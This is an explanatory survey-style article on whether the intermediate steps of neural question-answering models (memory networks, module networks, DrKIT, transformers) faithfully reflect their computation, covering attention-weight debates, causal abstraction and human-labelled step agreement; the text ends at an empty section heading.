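# Faithfulness and interpretability of intermediate reasoning in neural question answering

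## How neural question answering models work and what it means to explain them

Neural question answering is the branch of machine learning that builds neural networks to answer questions in ordinary language. The network may draw on a passage or image that comes with the question, on a large collection of documents, or only on facts it learned during training. Some questions need a single fact, but when a question needs several facts in a chain, it becomes hard to say how the network got its answer.

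*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as a test case. Completing it takes two facts, that spiders spin webs and that they have eight legs, so researchers call it a two-hop question. The spider, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is the bridge entity. *Hopping Too Late* uses the same term for John Lennon in a question whose answer is Yoko Ono.

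A model that completes the prompt with "8" may have identified the animal as a spider and then retrieved its number of legs. It may instead have learned a direct association between webs and eight legs from text in which they occur together, and answered without identifying the spider. That would be a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. The output is the same in both cases. Explaining the model means making a claim about which process occurred, and a network that learned only from right and wrong answers provides no record of that process.

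### One answer, worked by hand

In an end-to-end differentiable model, every operation between question and answer is a smooth function, so a small change to any internal number produces a small, computable change in the answer. After comparing the predicted answer with the right one, the training program can therefore work backwards through the operations, using the chain rule, to find the direction of change for each parameter (the gradient) that would have made the right answer more probable. Training this way doesn't require anyone to specify the intermediate steps.

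The end-to-end memory network, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, introduced, is simple enough to run on paper. It stores a set of statements and reads them several times, and each reading is a "hop". Every statement has two vectors: $m_i$, which the network matches against the question, and $c_i$, which the statement contributes once it matches. The question itself becomes a vector $u$. One hop is then

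$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = u + o.$$

The attention weights come from the softmax function, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Here is the web question with three statements and made-up vectors of three numbers each. The first coordinate stands for webs, the second for spider (positive) or ant (negative), and the third for eight (positive) or six (negative). Sukhbaatar and colleagues used vectors of 20 or 50 numbers, and the coordinates in a trained network have no labels.

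| Statement | $m_i$ | $c_i$ | Weight, hop 1 | Weight, hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders spin webs | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.965 | 0.024 |
| Spiders have eight legs | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 0.018 | 0.976 |
| Ants have six legs | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −4) | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The question starts as $u = (2, 0, 0)$. Its dot products with the three matching vectors are 4, 0 and 0, so nearly all the weight goes to "Spiders spin webs". The weighted sum $o$ is (0, 3.86, 0), and the updated query is (2, 3.86, 0), which has a spider component that the question lacked. On the second hop, the dot products are 4, 7.72 and −7.72, so the weight moves to "Spiders have eight legs", and $o$ is about (0, 0.1, 3.9). The network adds this to the query and multiplies the result by a final matrix $W$, which has one row per possible answer. With the row (0, 0, 1) for "eight" and (0, 0, −1) for "six", the scores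 are 3.9 and −3.9, and a softmax gives "eight" a probability above 0.999.

(The toy network uses the same vectors on both hops. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried a version of that, with an extra learned matrix in the query update, and also a version in which one hop's output vectors become the next hop's matching vectors.)

If the first number in the first statement's $m_i$ increases from 2 to 2.1, the statement's weight on hop 1 rises from 0.965 to 0.971, and the change carries through to the answer. An earlier design, the Memory Network, picked the single best-matching statement at each hop. There, the same increase changes nothing because the same statement is still picked, so there is no gradient to follow. Its developers therefore had to mark which statements supported the answer to every training question. The softmax removed that need, but it left the attention weights to enter the training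 objective only through their effect on the answer.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' networks worked well enough. On 20 families of synthetic stories, with 1,000 training questions for each, the best networks had a mean error between 12 and 13 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the Memory Network trained on marked statements. On stories that need two supporting facts, adding a second hop cut the error from 62 percent to 15.6 percent. The weights can also look much like reasoning. For one story followed by "Where is the milk?", the first two hops put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on "John took the milk there", the third put 1.00 on "John moved to the hallway", and the network answered "hallway". Sukhbaatar and colleagues present such cases as the model learning to focus on the right sentences. They may well be right, but these are chosen examples, and it is not obvious what the second hop was for,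 since it focused on the same sentence as the first.

### Module networks and differentiable retrieval

A neural module network assembles a different network for each question out of reusable parts, whereas a memory network repeats one operation. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) answers questions about images, using an off-the-shelf grammatical parser to turn a question such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" into a layout of modules. Two "attend" modules produce heat-maps of the red shapes and the circles, a "re-attend" module shifts the circle map upward, a "combine" module intersects the maps, and a "measure" module checks whether anything is left. Training adjusts the modules jointly but leaves the parser fixed. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) makes the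 parser learnable too. It turns "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" into the program relocate(find-max-num(filter(find()))). Each module passes on a probability distribution instead of a hard choice, which keeps the program's execution differentiable. The modules are named for what their designers intended them to do, so whether a "filter" module actually filters has to be tested.

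DrKIT, the system of Dhingra, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Reasoning over a Virtual Knowledge Base*, works at the scale of Wikipedia. A knowledge base is a graph of entities joined by named relations, and DrKIT treats plain text as if it were one. Dhingra (2020), in *Differentiable reasoning over text*, gives the example "What is the size of the COVID-19 virus?" A system has to get from the disease to SARS-CoV-2 and from there to 50–200 nanometres, and the document with the size may share no words with the question. Each hop is one equation:

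$$v_{\text{next}} = B\,[\,T_K(q_R) \odot A v\,].$$

The vector $v$ is a weighted list of entities. The matrix $A$ expands it to every mention in the corpus that occurs alongside one of those entities. $T_K(q_R)$ contains the $K$ mentions whose stored vectors best match the relation $R$ that the question asks about, and the elementwise product $\odot$ keeps only the mentions in both sets. $B$ then maps these mentions back to the entities they refer to. For a two-hop question, DrKIT applies the operation twice and is trained only on the final answer.

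Dhingra and colleagues trained only part of the system end to end. They first trained the mention encoder on facts from an existing knowledge base, then froze the index, because every later update to the encoder would have meant recomputing every mention's vector. A successor, *Reasoning Over Virtual Knowledge Bases With Open Predicate Relations* (2021), builds its index without knowledge-base facts.

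DrKIT's intermediate step is a list of entities that anyone can read. Dhingra and colleagues checked this list for 100 two-hop questions about films that DrKIT had answered correctly. The intermediate answer was also correct for 83 of them. The other 17 all asked about genre, as in "What are the genres of the films directed by Justin Simien?", and their intermediate lists already contained the final answer. The model had gone from director to genre in the first hop and copied the result in the second. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this shortcut. Training with the intermediate answers supplied raised two-hop accuracy only from 0.860 to 0.871 and slightly lowered three-hop accuracy.

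### Transformers that answer from their parameters

Today's widely used language models are transformers, and they can answer questions without consulting any text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this closed-book question answering. The model receives only the question and must supply the facts from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These facts are its parametric knowledge, and larger models have more of it. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy rose with size across a family of small models, though a passage containing the answer still greatly improved every model's accuracy.

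A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some scaling, and the order of the two additions,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}.$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, using softmax weights much like those of the memory network. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. The vector at a given layer and position, $h_\ell$, is called a hidden state. All the layers read from and write to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer this way. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final hidden state into a score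 for every token in the vocabulary, as $W$ did in the toy network. For the web prompt, the model's answer comes from the scores at the final word, "is", where "8" should get the highest score.

Transformers also resemble memory networks in their feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer computes $f(xK^\top)V$, matching the incoming vector $x$ against the rows of $K$ and using the results to weight the rows of $V$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that this is almost identical to a memory network's reading step, except that it has no softmax. The memory network's slots hold sentences about spiders and ants, whereas the transformer's hold learned vectors without labels. The transformer is also trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so nothing in training designates a hidden state to represent "spider".

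*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that if a model computes in serial steps, intermediate results such as "spider" should appear in the residual stream, because the stream is the bottleneck between layers. This argument doesn't apply to a model that links "webs" directly to "eight", because that model never computes the bridge entity.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

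Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that much earlier work conflated. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Suppose a developer trains a second network on explanations written by people and uses it to justify the first network's decisions. The justifications will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the first network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with such an explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons.

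Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model attended to. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out user performance as a measure of faithfulness. They also rule out human ratings of explanations, because people who could tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by people are unsuitable too, because they shift the evaluation towards what the model should have done rather than what it did. Claims that a model is inherently interpretable still need testing, even if its design looks transparent.

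By that standard, the 83 correct intermediate answers in DrKIT are weak evidence of faithfulness on their own, since they show agreement with what a person would expect. But DrKIT's architecture does make the first hop's list constrain the answer, because the second hop can only reach mentions that occur alongside the entities on that list. In the 17 genre cases, the list even accurately records the shortcut the model took, and it would be unfaithful to explain those cases by saying that DrKIT first found the films.

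Testing for faithfulness is hard partly because the field has no agreed formal definition of it. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on a few unstated assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The genre questions cast some doubt on this assumption, since a model that did look up Justin Simien's films first would give the same genres. Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Tests that delete the supposedly important words and check whether the prediction changes also assume that the parts of the input contribute independently.

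Most such tests count a method as unfaithful if its explanation diverges from the model on a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation, so some input will always expose a gap. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which models, tasks, or regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, the description "DrKIT answers in two hops" may be adequate for many questions about films but fails for some about genre. The proposal's weakness is that "enough" has no definition yet, which Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge by leaving the formal criteria to future work.

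### Present, used and reported

"The model thinks of a spider" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. It can mean that the spider can be recovered from the hidden states, for instance with a lens, a method that turns a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary words. It can mean that the model uses its representation of the spider, so that changing the representation would change the answer. Or it can mean that the model's output mentions a spider.

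*Verbalizable Representations* found "spider" near the top of the lens's list at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the hidden states with the corresponding ant component, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". So on this prompt the model used a representation of "spider" that never appeared in its output.

A model can represent information without using that representation for a given task. In another experiment from the same study, Claude read passages in Spanish and performed different tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of them. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Something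 in the model clearly still carried the information that the text was Spanish, but the representation that the lens could read was not driving the continuation. Anyone claiming that a model uses a piece of information therefore has to specify which representation of it they mean.

Reports can fail to match the other two just as easily. A model asked why it answered "8" may well write that spiders spin webs and have eight legs. It could write that sentence whether or not a spider figured in the original computation, because the sentence is true and common. Reasoning written before the answer is different because the model can attend to those words as it continues, though it can also ignore them. Researchers train latent reasoning models to carry out intermediate steps as vectors, so these models produce hidden states but no written steps to check.

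## Why training on answers leaves the intermediate steps undetermined

Suppose a network answers a question $x$ in two steps. The first step, $f$, computes a middle result, and the second, $g$, turns that into an answer, so the whole network computes $g(f(x))$. Training compares only the final answer with the right one. Now take any invertible function $\varphi$, meaning one whose effect another function, $\varphi^{-1}$, can undo exactly. A second network could apply $\varphi$ at the end of its first step and $\varphi^{-1}$ at the start of its second:

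$$\tilde g(\tilde f(x)) = g(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).$$

The two networks give the same answer to every possible question, so they have the same loss on any training set, even though their intermediate results may be completely different.

Suppose we flip the sign of the second coordinate in every vector of the toy memory network. After the first hop the query is now (2, −3.86, 0), which under the old labels means "ant". But the matching vectors for the two statements about legs have flipped as well, so the dot products are still 4, 7.72 and −7.72, and the network still answers "eight". More generally, if we multiply $u$ and every $c_i$ by any invertible matrix $R$, multiply every $m_i$ by the transpose of $R^{-1}$, and replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, every attention weight and answer probability stays the same.

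This kind of recoding is fairly harmless, because anyone who works out the code can still find the spider in the query. Moving computation from one step to another is a more serious problem.

### Three dogs, two of them black

A picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the question is "How many black dogs are there?" A module network might answer it with a "find dogs" module, a "filter black" module and a count. Each of the two modules returns one number per object.

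| Step | Intended modules | Alternative modules |
|---|---|---|
| Find dogs | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Filter black | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Count | 2 | 2 |

In the alternative network, "find dogs" picks out only the black dogs rather than all the dogs, and "filter black" then does nothing. Both networks count 2 and earn the same reward. But the alternative network's intermediate result is not just a recoding of the other's, because it no longer records whether the third object was a brown dog or a cat.

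Training on other questions can rule out the alternative network. If "find dogs" receives only the word "dogs", the alternative network will also answer 2 to "How many dogs are there?", and training will penalise it. But if the module receives the whole question, it can return the black dogs for one question and all the dogs for the other, and both networks will give the same answers. Researchers check for this by comparing module outputs with intermediate steps annotated by people.

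Fixing the second step in advance can still leave the first undetermined. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network recognises concepts in the input and a fixed program computes the answer from them. The program can't learn to undo a recoding of the concepts. But according to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the network can still relabel its concepts in any way $\alpha$ that leaves the program's output $\beta$ unchanged, so that $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible while getting the concepts wrong.

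The usual example is a network that sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that the network could read every pair that adds up to 10 as (8, 2) and never make an error on those sums. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) counts the equally good solutions and finds that labels can guarantee the true concepts only if each label follows from a single combination of concepts. The label 10 fails this condition because nine ordered pairs of digits add up to it.

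The count assumes that the network can read the two images jointly. If it instead reads each image separately, with the same weights, and trains on every combination of digits, the sums determine the digits. A sum of 0 can only be 0 + 0, and once the network reads zeros correctly, the sum of a zero and any other digit identifies that digit. If the training set leaves out enough combinations, the ambiguity returns. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* removes it with one labelled image per digit.

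The architecture, the starting values and the optimiser all make training more likely to reach some solutions than others, and the intended solution may well be among the likely ones. But this bias doesn't come from the answers, so low loss is no evidence that it is towards the intended solution.

### Concepts that share units

Even a network that computes the intended middle result may not store it in any one place. The toy network had a coordinate for each contrast it needed, but in trained networks a concept is often spread over many units (the individual numbers in a hidden state), and each unit helps represent many concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

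For example, two units can represent three concepts if "spider" is the direction (1, 0), "ant" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "bee" is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only one animal is present, a layer that takes these dot products and sets negative results to zero can recover it perfectly. If a spider and an ant are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the spider and the ant each score 0.5 instead of 1. No unit stands for the spider alone, and setting the first unit to zero would disturb all three concepts.

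*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes three hypotheses about how networks encode information: in individual units, in linear directions or subspaces like the ones above, or in arbitrary non-linear patterns. It cites strong evidence that at least some concepts are encoded non-linearly. A method that looks only for directions could miss these.

### The dispute over attention weights

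Attention weights seem to offer a way around the problem, because anyone can read them and the answer depends on them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether they explain predictions. Most of their models used a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word in both directions, so each word's hidden state can carry information about any other word. An attention layer averaged these hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included classification, inference between sentences, and question answering over CNN news articles and three families of the synthetic stories that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used.

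Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to that word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On the question answering tasks, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was between 0.17 and 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84, though those models answered questions noticeably worse. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the encoder mixing information between words before attention weighs them.

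Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. For a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. They ran a similar search for every input, looking for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output distribution by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. The search often found weights that were almost as different as possible. It mostly failed for patients whom the model judged to have diabetes, probably because a few words in their records are enough to identify the disease.

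Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each input and inserted them into the network, whereas a trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. A binary classifier reduces perhaps 179 weights to one number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

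Their experiments covered only binary classification. When they forced the attention weights to be uniform, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) barely changed on two news tasks, falling on one from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped these tasks, since attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. They also trained models from eight random starting points, and this alone made the weights vary a good deal for patients without diabetes.

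Wiegreffe and Pinter made the search fairer by training a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. The second model did this, but its predictions matched less closely than those in Jain and Wallace's search when its weights moved equally far from the originals. They then gave both models' weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that the second model's weights lacked. But on one of the four data sets, which covered types of anaemia, the two sets of weights were about equally useful.

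The second model provides a real example of the non-uniqueness argument. The two trained networks have nearly the same outputs but different intermediate weights, so the outputs don't determine the weights. This doesn't show that the first model's weights misdescribe the first model, just as the alternative dog counter doesn't show that the intended one failed to find the dogs. The correlations are better evidence on that point, though Jain and Wallace caution that gradients are no ground truth either. There is also less evidence for alternative weights in question answering. When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the trained second model to question answering and inference, the method failed to produce different weights. That may be a limit of the method, but it leaves open whether the classification result carries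 over.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Once training is over, there is only one network to explain, and every number in it is available. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out when a simple step-by-step algorithm counts as a true description of it. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no overlaps, and a function that translates the values of those units into a value of the variable. It ignores any units left over. The algorithm is then an abstraction of the network if

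$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ on the network $\mathcal{L}$ that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. "Solve" stands for running the system, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same thing as making the matching intervention in the algorithm.

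Researchers use interchange interventions, a form of patching. They run the network on one input, set the units aligned with one of the algorithm's variables to the values they take on another input, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

This test can distinguish the two dog counters. In a second picture, the first object is a cat and the other two are black dogs, so "find dogs" returns (0, 1, 1) in both networks. We then insert that result into the run on the original picture, where only the first two objects are black. The intended filter keeps only the second object, so the count is 1, as the algorithm predicts. The alternative filter lets everything through, so the count is 2.

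To deal with recodings and shared units, Geiger and colleagues allow an invertible map to be applied to the hidden state before the swap and its inverse afterwards. In one of their examples, a network rotates two binary inputs by 20 degrees, and its next step undoes the rotation to compute whether both are 1. Rotating the coordinates back gives each input its own variable again. The method therefore treats a recoded network as running the same algorithm, which seems right. It helps less with true superposition, because an invertible linear map of two units cannot give three concepts a coordinate each.

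### Several explanations of one network

Training on answers does not determine a unique algorithm, but this would matter much less if causal abstraction identified a single algorithm for each network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

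Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on this network and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

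Some of these conflicts are mild. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which may only mean that the network has redundant copies. A conflict between two different algorithms that both pass is harder to dismiss. Toy networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem, since training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. But the last layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

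If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so will serve, even if it isn't unique. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But predicting or controlling a model isn't enough to establish whether it looked up the spider before the legs. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, as Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one candidate. They suggest stricter tests, and note that interchange intervention accuracy only partly implements causal abstraction, which also requires an account of the units that an explanation leaves out.

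### Arbitrarily complex maps

Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem with the invertible maps. They proved that if the map can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps that use values arising from real inputs. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
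- Every layer's hidden state still identifies the input exactly.
- At every layer, some hidden state would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a hidden state that identifies its input contains enough information to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. A complex enough map can compute this output itself and choose a hidden state that makes the network produce it, in which case the agreement with the algorithm comes from the map.

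The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first determines the order of the names, then picks the answer. With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance.

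That makes it attractive to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. But this restriction is an assumption about how the network encodes information, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that it is the right one here. Linear maps can still produce false positives, because *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

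Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. A map that has captured a general step, such as working out the order of the names, should still be accurate on new names.

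*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every method on a randomised network too. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A random-weights control would expose the non-linear maps above, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit a trained network. For that, the paper recommends richer interventions and, if several explanations still fit, reporting all of them. It also argues that even if a network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it, as realists hold, they still need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

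Researchers rarely state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a cause. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined 10 interpretability papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. They propose that researchers list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

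## Comparing a model's steps with steps marked by people

Researchers can compare a network's steps with results marked by people when its answers alone don't show what the steps do. Neural module networks suit this comparison because each module is named for the result it should return. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few examples by eye. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how well each module's output agreed with the results people had marked.

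The experiments used one network for images and one for text. The image network takes two photographs and a sentence, and classifies the sentence as true or false. For "All the dogs are black", it runs a program whose modules find the dogs, filter for the black ones, count both groups, and compare the counts. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. The text network answers questions about passages such as reports of American football games, and its modules distribute probability over the words of the passage.

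Experts drew the correct boxes for each step of 536 image examples. For 215 text questions, annotators marked the words each module should pick out. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every example so that parsing errors wouldn't lower the modules' scores.

### Scoring the modules

On images, a module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box is right if its overlap with a marked box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are right, recall is the share of marked boxes that the module found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

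In the alternative dog counter from the previous section, "find dogs" returned only the two black dogs out of three. With one box per dog, that step has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The "filter black" step, which removes nothing, has an F1 of 1. Merging two steps into one therefore lowers a network's score only a little on this measure.

On text, the score for a module is

$$I = -\sum_i \log q_i,$$

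where $q_i$ is the total probability that the module gives to the words of the $i$-th marked phrase. Lower is better, but a module that should return two phrases can't reach zero, because it has to divide its probability between them. The best it can do is $2 \log 2$, or about 1.4.

| Image network | Accuracy | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Summing counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
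| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible agreement was 0.89, because the detector doesn't always propose a suitable box. A transformer without modules reached an accuracy of 71.7 percent.

The most accurate module network was the one whose modules agreed least with the annotators. Its agreement score of 0.11 is much lower than merged steps alone would produce. In one example, its "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still returned the correct number, three. The program was therefore a badly misleading account of how this network reached its answers.

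The exact scores depend on the averaging method. The table averages over examples. Pooling all the boxes gives the flexible counter 0.11 and the best variant 0.38, with a ceiling of 0.77. Averaging over every use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55, a much smaller gap, with a ceiling of 0.92. The flexible counter comes last and the best variant first each time. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the images. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, and it is hard to draw a box around water or grass.

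On text, the network trained without labels for its steps had an error score of 11.2. Supervising some module outputs cut this to 6.5, and the F1 score for the answers rose from 65.3 to 65.7.

### Why the remedies work

The flexible counter passes a weighted sum of vectors describing the contents of the boxes through a small neural network. Those vectors come from a transformer that has already processed the sentence and every box. The counter can therefore learn to recognise black dogs itself, which leaves little need for "find" and "filter" to do so.

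The summing counter only adds up the probabilities it receives. If the count is too high, the gradient pushes those probabilities down, so the earlier modules have to select the boxes. But summing counts a dog twice when two boxes overlap on it, and counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one dog. The graph counter learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes with fewer than 300 parameters, and it doesn't receive the descriptive vectors either.

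But even with a weak counter, a model can merge steps if "find dogs" has access to the word "black". It often does, because a transformer's vector for "dogs" also carries information about the surrounding words. To remove this information, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word a module wasn't attending to, then ran the transformer on what was left. In one example, the original "find" module selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because its vector for "llamas" carried information from the word "eating" and none of them was eating. Without the context, it selected the correct boxes. Removing the context lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

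Supervision gives the modules a direct signal about their own outputs, which the final answers can't provide. For images, Subramanian and colleagues pretrained "find" and "filter" on another data set that had questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and known object locations. For text, they used simple rules to guess which numbers and dates two of the modules should return. The text versions of "find" and "filter" had no such labels, but their error scores also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6 for "find" and from 16.9 to 10.7 for "filter".

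The choice of modules also affects agreement. One version of the text network included a module that could read an answer straight from the passage. Removing it improved agreement (the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9) but lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points. Subramanian and colleagues also report that agreement got worse when they removed the modules for sorting and comparing (the error was 8.4). Without a module that picks the longest touchdown, the "find touchdowns" step has to pick it. The result is less clear than they suggest, because 8.4 is worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the 11.2 of the network without step labels.

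### How many labels a step needs

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* had earlier considered labelling concepts to address reasoning shortcuts, but labels are expensive. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried using only one labelled image per concept. Their networks turn each labelled image into a reference vector and classify new images by their distance from these vectors, while a fixed program checks the final answers. Even a few labels add missing information, because accuracy on the answers can't distinguish correct concepts from faulty ones, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out.

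On sums of handwritten digits, with many combinations left out of training, one label per digit raised the F1 score for the digits from 0.04 to 0.96. On patterns of coloured shapes, the score for shapes and colours rose from 0.25 to 0.94. Ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images, plus altered copies of them, reached 0.55 on digits and 0.91 on shapes. The reference vectors therefore improved the digit score substantially, but nearly all of the improvement on shapes came from the labels.

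Real driving scenes were much harder. The network had to give the reasons, such as a red light, for a driving action. Using 126 annotated images raised its F1 score for the reasons only from 0.08 to 0.16. Scores varied by about 0.15 between runs, so even this improvement is uncertain.

### Agreement, generalization and dependence

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether modules that perform the steps they are named for cope better with new questions, and the results differed between text and images. In one test, the text network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then answered questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising its modules raised its F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. The image tests used longer programs, programs with more filters, and a combination of modules that was absent from training. In these tests, the flexible counter tended to generalize best,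 although it had the lowest agreement. The text result may owe more to the labels than to faithfulness itself, because both kinds of question require finding the right numbers.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that human labels describe what a model should have done. This objection is weaker for module networks because the program is itself the explanation and implies what each module will return, so the labels test whether the module returns it. They don't test whether the answer depends on the module. With the summing counter, the architecture guarantees this dependence because the counter receives only the modules' probabilities. The flexible counter could still get its number from the descriptive vectors, even if "find" matched the annotators perfectly.

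### Marking the sentences that support an answer

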